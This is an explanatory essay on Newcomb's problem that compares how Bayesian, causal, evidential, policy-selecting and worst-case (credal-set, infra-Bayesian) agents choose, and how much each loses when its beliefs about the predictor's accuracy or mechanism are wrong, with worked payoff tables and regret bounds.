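# When an agent is wrong about its predictor: Bayesian, worst-case and infra-Bayesian decision-making

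## Predictors, decision rules and sets of probabilities

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice and fills two boxes according to the forecast before the agent decides which boxes to take. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate since then have produced no consensus.

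Most of that debate takes the agent's beliefs for granted. Neal, for instance, stipulates that the people choosing know how accurate the predictor is, on evidence strong enough for them to ignore the chance of a mistake. Without that condition, the agent may believe in a predictor that does not exist, mistake a good one for a poor one, or be unable to describe how the forecast works. How badly it then performs depends partly on the form of its beliefs. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility it considers and picks the option with the best expected outcome. Other agents leave some possibilities without probabilities and pick the option whose worst case is best.

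A predictor is anything that forecasts an agent's choice, or its general way of choosing, and lets the forecast affect the outcome. Neal argues that someone with ample funds could build a fairly accurate one today by sorting people into categories and forecasting that each person will do what others in their category have mostly done before. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, mention human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style.

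### The boxes and their payoffs

The transparent box always holds 1. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take the opaque box alone (one-boxing), and 0 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both (two-boxing). By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has made its forecast and the contents of both boxes are fixed.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
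|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

Aryal and colleagues used these amounts when they tested a small working agent. The better-known version has a thousand dollars in the transparent box and a million in the opaque one.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probability of each action, in every situation. Newcomb's problem contains only one situation, so a single number describes a policy: the one-boxing rate p, the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. Accuracy, written α, measures how closely the forecast follows the policy, from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for a perfect predictor. In the model of Aryal and colleagues the predictor reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

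p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The formula can be read as a mixture. With probability 2α − 1, the forecast is drawn with the policy's own probability p of one-boxing; otherwise a fair coin decides it. At α = 0.5 the coin always decides, so the policy has no influence on the boxes. This is one way for a predictor to be absent. Another is for somebody to leave the opaque box empty whatever the agent's policy. No value of α describes that case, because the formula makes the boxes independent of the policy only at α = 0.5, where the opaque box is full half the time.

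The value of a policy follows directly. The agent gets the opaque box whatever it does, and collects the extra 1 only when it two-boxes, so its expected reward is

V(p) = 10 × (p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)) + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

A pure two-boxer (p = 0) therefore earns 11 − 10α. This agrees with the table of payoffs, where the two-boxer gets 11 if the predictor errs, which has probability 1 − α, and 1 otherwise. A pure one-boxer (p = 1) earns 10α. The difference is 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better when α is below 0.55. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

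| Accuracy α | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two prizes. If the opaque box can hold r times as much as the transparent one, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2 + 1/(2r), which is 0.55 for a ratio of 10 and 0.5005 for the usual ratio of 1,000. With the usual prizes, one-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Nozick nevertheless presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, who favours two-boxing in realistic cases, thinks Nozick misjudged what people would do.

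The predictor in this model reads the agent's policy but cannot foresee how a random choice will turn out. If an agent one-boxes half the time, even a perfect predictor (α = 1) fills the opaque box only half the time, and its forecast matches the agent's act only half the time. Nozick avoided this issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. The model above has no such penalty, but an agent that knows α still gains nothing by randomizing, because V is linear in p and its maximum is therefore at an endpoint.

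### How three decision theories choose

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each act by its effects. Its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so it assigns the same probability q to the box being full whichever act it considers. One-boxing then has an expected value of 10q and two-boxing 10q + 1, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the value of q. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument from an imaginary friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent may as well follow that advice without hearing it. Because the choice does not depend on the predictor's accuracy α, a causal agent with badly mistaken beliefs about α acts just as it would with correct ones, and earns 11 − 10α on average either way.

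Under evidential decision theory, the agent judges each act by how good the news of it would be. The probability of a full box is then α given one-boxing and 1 − α given two-boxing. The expected values are 10α and 11 − 10α, so the agent one-boxes when it believes α exceeds 0.55. At 95% accuracy, the figure in Schwarz's worked example, these payoffs give 9.5 for one-boxing and 1.5 for two-boxing. Neal points out that the calculation also assumes that nothing the agent knows about itself changes its estimate of the predictor's accuracy on either act. He discusses a story in which the predictor has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. The predictor's record of 99% correct forecasts then gives her no reason to one-box.

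Other theories have the agent choose a policy instead of an act. Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) contains the first version of what became updateless decision theory, and McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) spells out the procedure. The agent computes the expected utility of adopting each possible mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best mapping once. When an input arrives, the agent returns the output that mapping assigns to it, without further weighing. In the closely related theory of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. A competent predictor models that procedure, so an agent that imagines the procedure giving a different answer must also imagine a different forecast. In Newcomb's problem no input arrives before the choice,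 and both theories maximize V(p), which means one-boxing above 0.55 and two-boxing below.

Evidential and policy-selecting agents therefore behave alike on these boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares separate them with the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision and would be the same whatever the agent decided.

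Whether one-boxing is *rational* is still disputed. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. In his textbook, Schwarz gives the two-boxers' answer that people who fly business class are also richer, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this view, one-boxers end up richer only because they had better boxes to choose from. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a forecast act, whatever reasoning led to it, and that any agent can get the larger prize by predictably taking one box. In a later critique, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz rejects this kind of success as the test of a rational choice. A causal theorist can accept every number in the table above and still deny that it ranks agents by rationality. V(p) measures what a policy earns, which is the right measure for working out how much an agent loses by holding a mistaken belief.

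### Beliefs that leave out the truth

All three theories start from probabilities. In the Bayesian account, these come from a prior, a distribution over hypotheses that the agent holds before seeing evidence and revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to a predictor of accuracy 0.9 and 0.2 to one that guesses by flipping a coin. Since V is also linear in α, only the average accuracy of 0.82 matters. One-boxing is worth 8.2 to this agent and two-boxing is worth 2.8.

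Guarantees about such an agent usually assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Under realizability, the agent's predictions provably come to match what happens under the policy it follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how much can go wrong without it. Its example is an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. If the assumption is true, the agent's forecasts approach the true bias. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the forecasts settle at 1/2, which misses the pattern but does little harm. A third sequence has one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to another flip like those in the run, just before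 the outcome switches, and this error persists however long the sequence continues.

Realizability is especially hard to satisfy when the environment contains a predictor. Gelb argues that if a predictor has a perfect model of an agent, the agent cannot have a perfect model of the predictor, because it would then contain a perfect model of itself. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that an agent must be able to compute with all its hypotheses and is therefore too big to fit inside any of them. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning does not always require simulation. For example, an unknown function on graphs might return either the size of the largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest set with no two points joined. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single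 query with a fully connected graph shows which one the function returns. The reply under the essay was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class anyone could specify and learn will contain an exact description of the real universe.

The objection has some force for Newcomb's problem. An agent can hold the hypothesis that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 without knowing how the predictor works, and if the hypothesis is right, the agent loses nothing by its ignorance. The agent runs into trouble when no such hypothesis fits, as with the box that is always empty, or when it has given the right one too little weight.

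### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An agent that does not trust itself to assign a probability can decline to assign one. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits about which the agent believes only that every even-numbered bit is 0, leaving it with Knightian uncertainty about the odd-numbered bits. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the agent could not average over all the possibilities. Kosoy answered that any average is a definite prediction about the odd bits, which the agent has no grounds to make.

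The usual way to represent such a belief is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. *Convex* means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and *closed* means that it contains its boundary. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as Kosoy's example of 0.3 to 0.45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The agent does not assign weights to the distributions.

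Each member gives a policy an expected value, and the lower expectation of the policy is the smallest of these. In symbols, for a credal set C and a policy π,

lower expectation of π = min over P in C of E_P(reward under π).

Suppose the agent's policy has no effect on the opaque box, and the chance that the box is full lies between 0.3 and 0.45. One-boxing then has an expected value between 3 and 4.5, and two-boxing between 4 and 5.5, so their lower expectations are 3 and 4. With a predictor, the distribution P depends on the policy π, so the agent has to find the minimum expected value separately for each policy.

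A maximin agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if an event occurs, and the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.45. A maximin agent declines the ticket, because its expected value could be as low as −0.1, while declining is worth 0 for certain. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several other rules for credal sets. A maximax agent goes by the best case and buys the ticket, for an expected gain of up to 0.05. Under E-admissibility, either choice is acceptable, since each is optimal for some member of the set. The maximin agent's caution therefore comes from its decision rule rather than from the credal set alone.

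Gelb illustrates these ideas with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor, Omega, knows the answers and can foresee what its opponent will say. Omega picks one question to ask, and the opponent may decline or bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question doesn't depend on his answers. He expects to be right half the time, for an average gain of 0.05, so he bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can ask him one that he gets wrong. His actual average is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. Ingrid holds a credal set containing every way in which Omega's selection might be linked to the true answers. For any pair of answers she plans to give, betting loses money on average under some member of the set,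 so she declines.

Bob loses because of his assumption about cause and effect, so the example is only limited evidence against Bayesian belief. A Bayesian who gave enough weight to the hypothesis "Omega picks the question I will get wrong" would also decline. Gelb considers that hypothesis an odd causal structure to have to believe in, though it is the correct one. Ingrid's refusal depends on her being unable to answer by tossing a fair coin that Omega cannot foresee. With such a coin, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set, and under maximin she would bet for the 0.05.

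Agents in different situations can be compared by their regret, which is the best value obtainable in the true situation minus the value that the agent's policy obtains there. A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor earns 1 when 10 was available, a regret of 9. A one-boxer who faces a predictor that guesses by coin flip earns 5 on average when 6 was available, a regret of 1. Regret depends on the true situation, which the agent may not know, whereas a lower expectation depends only on what the agent believes. A maximin agent can therefore secure the best guarantee its credal set allows and still have large regret if the true situation is much better than the worst case.

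Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020, in the first post collected on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. It is a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world. Each hypothesis is a credal set or a generalization of one. The agent puts an ordinary prior over these hypotheses, so it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

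## Ways of being wrong about a predictor, and what they cost a Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent facing the two boxes can misjudge how accurate the predictor is, whether there is one, what it reads, or how it works. Some of these mistakes don't reduce the agent's payoff. Others reduce it by 1, 9, or occasionally more, depending on the direction of the mistake.

### Accuracy and track records

The simplest mistake is to have the wrong value for α, such as believing 0.6 when the truth is 0.9. An agent can easily make this mistake by taking α from the predictor's track record. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds the opaque box empty. An agent that uses 0.9 for α expects 9 from one-boxing and gets 0. Neal avoids this case by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for people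 who take one box and people who take two. If the two accuracies differ, one-boxing is better only when they add up to more than 1.1. In this example they are 0 and 1, which add up to only 1, so two-boxing is better.

A predictor's record can also be accurate for most people but not for the agent. In Neal's variation on the story of the philosophy student, she has only just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence. The predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting the few with her background, so she may doubt that the figure applies to her.

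Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks how average payoffs would change if a policy-maker could change everyone's decision theory, for example through education. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education level may forecast people's current choices well, but its forecasts would not change if those people came to reason differently. One that also measures eye movements or neural activity might detect the change. Sjölander finds that two-boxing theories do better when switching theories would shift the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the prizes, which is 0.1 here. In the formula for V, that shift is 2α − 1, so the threshold is again α = 0.55. V depends on how much the forecast would change with the agent's policy, which a good record may overstate. Sjölander assumes that the agents' own models are correct, so the result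 gives the threshold but not how much an agent loses by being wrong about the predictor.

### Believing in a predictor that is not there

Suppose an agent assigns probability w to there being a perfect predictor and 1 − w to there being none. Without a predictor, the opaque box is full with some probability q whatever the agent's policy. One-boxing then earns 9 more than two-boxing if the predictor exists, and 1 less if it doesn't. So the agent one-boxes when 9w exceeds 1 − w, that is, when w is above 0.1. The choice doesn't depend on q, so the agent doesn't need to know whether, without a predictor, the box is filled by a coin flip or always left empty. The agent loses 1 if it wrongly believes in the predictor and 9 if it wrongly disbelieves in it.

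John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, also makes the answer depend on whether the being exists. If the chance were 1 in 10, John Q would cultivate a disposition to take one box, for an expected gain of about 99,000 with the usual prizes. The calculation leaves out any loss when there is no being, presumably because nobody would then offer the boxes. If so, the disposition's only drawback is the effort of acquiring it. If somebody would offer the boxes even without the being, a 1 in 10 chance that it exists is exactly the break-even point for taking one box with prizes of 1 and 10. John Q thinks the real chance is too small to justify the effort.

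Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers to a disagreement about which game the agent is in. One-boxers suppose that the predictor controls how its forecast depends on the choice, while the agent controls how likely each choice is. Two-boxers suppose that the predictor controls only how likely each forecast is, while the agent chooses independently of the forecast. These suppositions conflict. For example, if an agent takes both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the forecast, the forecasts cannot always match its choices. They call the predictor's accuracy a red herring because the conflict arises at almost any accuracy, though accuracy still determines which choice pays more within the one-boxers' game. The usual statement of the problem does not specify the game, so the agent needs a belief about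 which one it is in, and that belief may be false.

### What the predictor reads

An agent that randomizes also has to consider what the predictor forecasts. The predictor might foresee the act itself, including how the agent's coin will land, or it might read the policy and fill the box with a probability equal to the policy's probability of one-boxing. Neal credits the second version to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In an earlier blog discussion, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) argued that quantum randomness in the brain would not remove the paradox if the predictor knew the brain's quantum state. Another predictor might read the policy and forecast whichever act is more likely. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that randomizes. The table gives the expected reward against a perfect predictor of each type.

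| Predictor | p = 1 | p = 0.51 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the act | 10 | 5.59 | 1 |
| Matches the policy's odds | 10 | 5.59 | 1 |
| Forecasts the likelier act | 10 | 10.49 | 1 |
| Penalizes randomizing | 10 | 0.49 | 1 |

Confusing the first two predictors does not change the agent's expected winnings at any accuracy, because the agent always takes the opaque box and the box is full equally often with both predictors. The actual winnings do differ. A randomizing agent gets either 10 or 1 with a predictor that foresees its act, but sometimes gets 0 or 11 with one that matches its odds.

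An agent loses more from the other confusions. If it expects the predictor to forecast whichever act is more likely, it will one-box slightly more than half the time, to collect the full opaque box and often the transparent one too. With a one-boxing probability of p = 0.51, it loses 4.41 if the predictor matches its odds and 9.51 if the predictor penalizes randomizing. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10 from all four predictors and forgoes at most 0.5.

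An agent cannot tell from a published accuracy which predictor it faces. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart and predicts each person's more likely choice is right 80% of the time. But anyone in the first half who knows how the predictor works can be certain that the opaque box is full.

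### Mechanisms the agent has not thought of

An agent might consider every accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and still have no hypothesis that fits its predictor. John Q mentions a being that believes greed is good, and considers it as likely as Newcomb's. Suppose this being fills the opaque box for two-boxers and leaves it empty for one-boxers. A one-boxer then gets 0, when two-boxing would have given 11. That is a larger loss than any value of α between 0.5 and 1 can produce. An agent that gave this being and an ordinary perfect predictor equal probability would expect 5 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing, so it would take both boxes, while an agent that had never thought of such a being would one-box.

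A false belief about how the predictor works can also be harmless. A commenter under John Q's post suggested that, if the being's record is genuine, the most likely explanation is that somebody can change the contents after the choice. An agent that believes the being forecasts its choice, but actually faces this trick, takes one box and collects 10.

### The price of a single wrong choice

When a Bayesian agent selects policies by V and makes only one choice, its beliefs about the predictor's accuracy affect that choice only through their mean, m. For example, an agent that thinks accuracies of 0.5 and 1 are equally likely has an m of 0.75. If the true accuracy is 0.75, the agent loses nothing, even though it assigned that value zero probability.

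The agent one-boxes if m is above 0.55 and two-boxes if it is below. Its regret depends on its choice and on the true accuracy.

| True accuracy α | Regret of one-boxing | Regret of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

Wrongly one-boxing costs 11 − 20α, which is at most 1, while wrongly two-boxing costs 20α − 11, which can reach 9. With the usual prizes, the maximum losses are $1,000 and $999,000 respectively. V already includes this asymmetry, which is why the threshold for w was as low as 0.1. The asymmetry therefore gives the agent no reason to lean further towards one-boxing than V implies.

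Both formulas equal 20 times the distance between α and 0.55. The agent chooses wrongly only if m and α lie on opposite sides of 0.55, and in that case α is at least as far from m as it is from 0.55. It follows that

regret ≤ 20 × |α − m|.

An agent that believes 0.54 when the truth is 0.56 makes the wrong choice and loses 0.2, while the bound is 0.4. If the truth is 0.9, the same agent loses 7, and the bound is 7.2.

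This is the simplest form of graceful degradation. The agent switches abruptly from never one-boxing to always one-boxing as m rises past 0.55, but the two acts are worth almost the same if the true accuracy is close to 0.55. The bound rules out a large loss from a small error, but it does not make the loss a smooth function of belief. If the true accuracy is 0.9 and m falls gradually from 0.9, the agent loses nothing until m falls below 0.55, and then it suddenly loses 7. By then, however, its belief is wrong by 0.35.

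### Graceful degradation beyond a single number

A similar bound holds when no value of α describes the truth. For any mechanism, the agent's regret is the amount by which it overrated its chosen policy, plus the amount by which it underrated the best policy, minus the margin by which it preferred its own choice. Its regret is therefore at most 2e if none of its estimates is off by more than e. Consider an agent that expects an accuracy of 0.9 and meets the being that rewards greed. It overrated one-boxing by 9 (expecting 9 and getting 0), underrated two-boxing by 9 (expecting 2 when 11 was available), and preferred one-boxing by 7. Its regret is 9 + 9 − 7 = 11. The bound, which is 18 here, holds even if the agent does not know the mechanism. But an agent with no hypothesis close to the truth has no reason to think its estimates are close either, so it cannot assume that the bound is small.

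Statisticians often measure the error in a belief by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) notes that, for a bounded utility function, errors in expected utility grow at most linearly with this distance. The payoffs of the two boxes lie between 0 and 11. If, for every policy, the agent's distribution over outcomes is within 0.01 of the true one, each of its estimates of expected payoff is off by at most 0.11 and its regret is at most 0.22.

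Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a result of this kind for agents that choose repeatedly and learn as they go. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and takes the act that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Let ε be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the distribution from which its situation really comes. Over H rounds, the wrong prior costs the agent at most

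2 × H² × ε × B

in expected reward, where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two acts. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that, for some priors, the cost really is this large up to a constant factor.

This result applies to a single round of the two-box problem. Because V is linear in p, choosing a policy against this predictor is equivalent to choosing between two slot machines that pay 10α and 11 − 10α on average. The largest gap between them is 9, so a wrong prior lowers a Thompson sampler's expected payoff by at most 18ε. The equivalence would fail if the predictor penalized randomizing, because Thompson sampling itself randomizes.

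Some Bayesian methods can lose a lot when their prior is only slightly wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an algorithm that always takes a particular act if its prior gives any probability to that act being best. A similar agent facing the boxes might take one box whenever it gives a perfect predictor a probability above zero. Suppose it gives 0.001 to a perfect predictor and the rest to a coin flip, and the coin flip is the truth. The average accuracy it expects of the predictor is wrong by only 0.0005, but it loses 1. An agent that maximized V could lose at most 0.01 from the same error, and with these beliefs it would two-box and lose nothing.

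The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't cover a maximizer of V either. It applies only when a small change in belief makes a small change in the probabilities of the agent's acts, and at 0.55 the maximizer switches completely from one act to the other. The maximizer is safe in the single-choice case because the two acts are nearly equal in V near 0.55.

### Why an unchanging choice is not a robust one

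A causal agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about the predictor's accuracy α, so it loses 9 to a perfect predictor even when it knows that the predictor is perfect. Its error is then zero but its regret is 9, so its regret cannot be bounded in proportion to its error. (A causal theorist would calculate regret with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and would find none.) An agent that always takes one box also ignores α, but it never loses more than 1 when the accuracy is between 0.5 and 1.

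An agent that follows causal decision theory can still take into account its beliefs about how the predictor works. Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts to forecast their choice almost perfectly. If the person couldn't tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation, their choice might be causing the forecast, and Neal concludes that causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. A causal agent that was wrong about the simulation could do worse because of its mistake, as other agents could.

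### Weber's game: who moves first?

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, replaces the predictor's accuracy with the agent's confidence about the order of moves. The predictor first puts an amount x, either 10 or nothing, in the opaque box. The agent then chooses without seeing the contents, believing with probability w that the predictor can observe its strategy afterwards and change the contents to 10 if it one-boxes, or to nothing if it two-boxes or randomizes. One-boxing is worth (1 − w)x + 10w to the agent, and two-boxing is worth (1 − w)x + 1. The term in x cancels, so the agent one-boxes when w is at least 0.1, the same threshold as for a perfect predictor that may not exist. For agents who dislike risk, the threshold depends on x. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the threshold is about 0.07 for an agent that expects the box to be full at the first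 step and 0.32 for one that expects it to be empty.

Weber assumes that the being wants to predict correctly and knows w, so it can work out what the agent will do and fill the box accordingly at the first step. Its forecast is always right, and the agent earns 10 if w is above the threshold and 1 if it is below. These payoffs depend on what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose the true chance that the being can revise the contents is 0.11 and the agent believes it is 0.09. The agent two-boxes, and the being foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets 1 instead of the 10 it would have got with the correct belief. If a coin flip had settled the initial contents, the same mistake would have lowered the agent's expected payoff by only 0.1. A false belief can also raise the payoff. If the being can never revise the contents, an agent that knows this earns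 1, while an agent that wrongly puts the chance at 0.11 earns 10.

"Robust" in Weber's title means that the argument assumes almost nothing about the being's aims beyond a preference for correct forecasts. It does not mean that the agent can safely hold a wrong prior. An agent with a wrong prior still one-boxes when its w is above 0.1, but a tiny error near that threshold can reduce its payoff by 9.

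In an appendix, Weber considers agents who keep their beliefs private. If their values of w are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a being that always expects one-boxing is right about 90% of the agents at these payoffs, and 99.9% at the usual ones. It fills the box for everyone at the first step. If it cannot revise the contents afterwards, disbelievers get 11 and believers get 10, so believers again lose 1. If it can, disbelievers get 1 instead of 10, so they again lose 9. Weber also shows that the being could get everyone to one-box by threatening a negative payoff, provided no agent puts w at 0. If the most sceptical agent puts w at 0.01, the threatened loss has to be 90.

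### Hoang's model: how much more does the predictor know?

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs, called Emma, and a part that decides, called Dan. Emma is not certain what Dan will do, and gives probability b to his taking one box. The predictor, Omega, is also a Bayesian. Emma believes that Omega started from her prior and has all her data and possibly more. Omega uses its data to form its own probability that Dan will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability.

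Emma doesn't know Omega's estimate, but she has a distribution over it with mean b and variance σ². If Dan one-boxes, that is evidence that Omega's estimate was high, and the probability of a full box rises to b + σ²/b. If he two-boxes, it falls to b − σ²/(1 − b). These probabilities differ by σ²/(b(1 − b)), and Emma prefers one-boxing when the difference is at least the ratio of the prizes, here 0.1.

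Suppose Emma thinks Dan is equally likely to one-box or two-box. If she expects Omega's estimate to be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the variance is 0.16 and the difference is 0.64. One-boxing is then worth 8.2 to her and two-boxing 2.8. If she expects estimates of 0.6 or 0.4, the difference is only 0.04, so one-boxing is worth 5.2 and two-boxing 5.8. If she thinks Omega has no data beyond her own, the variance is zero and she prefers two-boxing whatever the prizes. Her preference therefore depends on how much she expects Omega's extra data to reveal about Dan.

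Hoang's theorem concerns what Emma prefers given her beliefs, and it holds whether or not those beliefs are true. The payoff, however, depends on whether they are true. If Emma expects Omega to estimate 0.9 or 0.1, but it has only her data, the box is full half the time whatever Dan does, and a one-boxing Dan loses 1. If she thinks Omega knows no more than she does, but it knows almost exactly what Dan will do, a two-boxing Dan loses nearly 9.

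The theorem also assumes that Emma believes Omega shares her prior and has all her data. Hoang expects the same pattern when each has data the other lacks, but doesn't prove it. For different priors, Hoang conjectures that Emma will still prefer one box if she gives some probability to Omega's actual prior and believes that Omega is close enough to omniscient.

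## Worst-case choice when the predictor's accuracy is known only within a range

A Bayesian agent that is unsure of the predictor's accuracy α averages over its uncertainty and acts on the mean. This requires a probability for each accuracy, and the agent may have no good way of choosing them. The Laplace criterion gives every possibility the same probability. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows that the result can depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. An investor who splits one economic scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, ends up preferring a different stock. The same can happen with the boxes. An agent that lists a perfect predictor and a guessing one gives each a probability of 0.5 and takes one box. If it then divides the guessers into ten kinds (coins, dice, cards and so on), the probability of a perfect predictor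 falls to 1/11, which is below the break-even point of 0.1, and the agent takes both boxes.

Suppose instead that the agent assumes only that α lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. It judges each policy by its lower expectation over that range.

The unknown quantity here is the predictor's accuracy, not the contents of the opaque box. Troffaes assumes that the unknown quantity does not depend on the agent's decision. Accuracy meets this condition, but the contents do not if the predictor does better than chance. An agent that treated the contents as the unknown would reason like a causal agent and take both boxes under every rule discussed below.

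### Choosing one act outright

Take first an agent that cannot randomize. One-boxing earns 10α, which is lowest at the bottom of the range, so it guarantees 10L. Two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, which is lowest at the top, so it guarantees 11 − 10U. The maximin agent one-boxes when 10L is greater than 11 − 10U, that is, when

L + U > 1.1.

If the agent knows only that the predictor is no worse than chance, the range runs from 0.5 to 1 and its endpoints sum to 1.5. The agent one-boxes, which guarantees 5, while two-boxing would guarantee 1. If the range is 0.5 to 0.58, the endpoints sum to 1.08 and the agent two-boxes, which guarantees 5.2 instead of the 5 from one-boxing.

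The condition holds exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.55. With these boxes, a maximin agent therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian agent that spreads its belief evenly over the range, as long as neither can randomize.

### Hedging with a coin

The two agents part company once they can randomize. It helps to rewrite the expected reward of a policy with one-boxing rate p as

V(p) = 5.5 + 20 × (α − 0.55) × (p − 0.5).

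Multiplying this out gives the earlier formula for V, but the new form makes it easy to see where each policy does worst. If p is above 0.5, the reward rises with α, so the worst accuracy is L. If p is below 0.5, the reward falls with α, so the worst accuracy is U. If p is exactly 0.5, the last term is zero and the reward is 5.5 at every accuracy.

There are then three cases, apart from ties when a limit is exactly 0.55:

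- If L is above 0.55, the guarantee of a policy with p above 0.5 grows with p, so the agent one-boxes outright and guarantees 10L.
- If U is below 0.55, the guarantee of a policy with p below 0.5 grows as p shrinks, so the agent two-boxes outright and guarantees 11 − 10U.
- If 0.55 lies between L and U, any p above 0.5 earns less than 5.5 at L, and any p below 0.5 earns less than 5.5 at U. The agent one-boxes half the time and guarantees 5.5.

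Troffaes describes maximin as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. In the third case, nature can pick an accuracy of 0.55, at which every policy earns 5.5, so no policy can guarantee more.

The coin works because it makes the agent's expected payoff independent of the predictor's accuracy, α. If the agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.5, a predictor that reads this policy forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.5(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which is 0.5 for any α. The opaque box is therefore full half the time. The agent takes both boxes half the time, which adds 1 to its payoff on those occasions.

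The guarantee applies to the average payoff. In a single game, an agent who flips the coin gets 0, 1, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/4. Against a perfect predictor, one-boxing without flipping the coin gives the agent 10 for certain.

The hedge also gives up a lot on average when the predictor is good. Its regret is 10 times the distance between α and 0.55, half of what the wrong pure choice would lose. Since 0.55 and the true accuracy both lie in the range, this regret is at most 10 × (U − L). An agent with a range of 0.54 to 0.56 loses at most 0.1, but one with a range of 0.5 to 1 loses 4.5 if the predictor is perfect. With the usual prizes and this wider range, the coin raises the guarantee from $500,000 to $500,500 but gives up $499,500 if the predictor is perfect.

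An agent has to be very pessimistic to prefer the coin. Denœux reviews the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best values and calls the weight on the worst value the pessimism index. If the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 1, one-boxing is worth 5 at worst and 10 at best, while the coin is worth 5.5 either way. The coin scores higher only if the pessimism index is above 0.9, and maximin corresponds to an index of 1.

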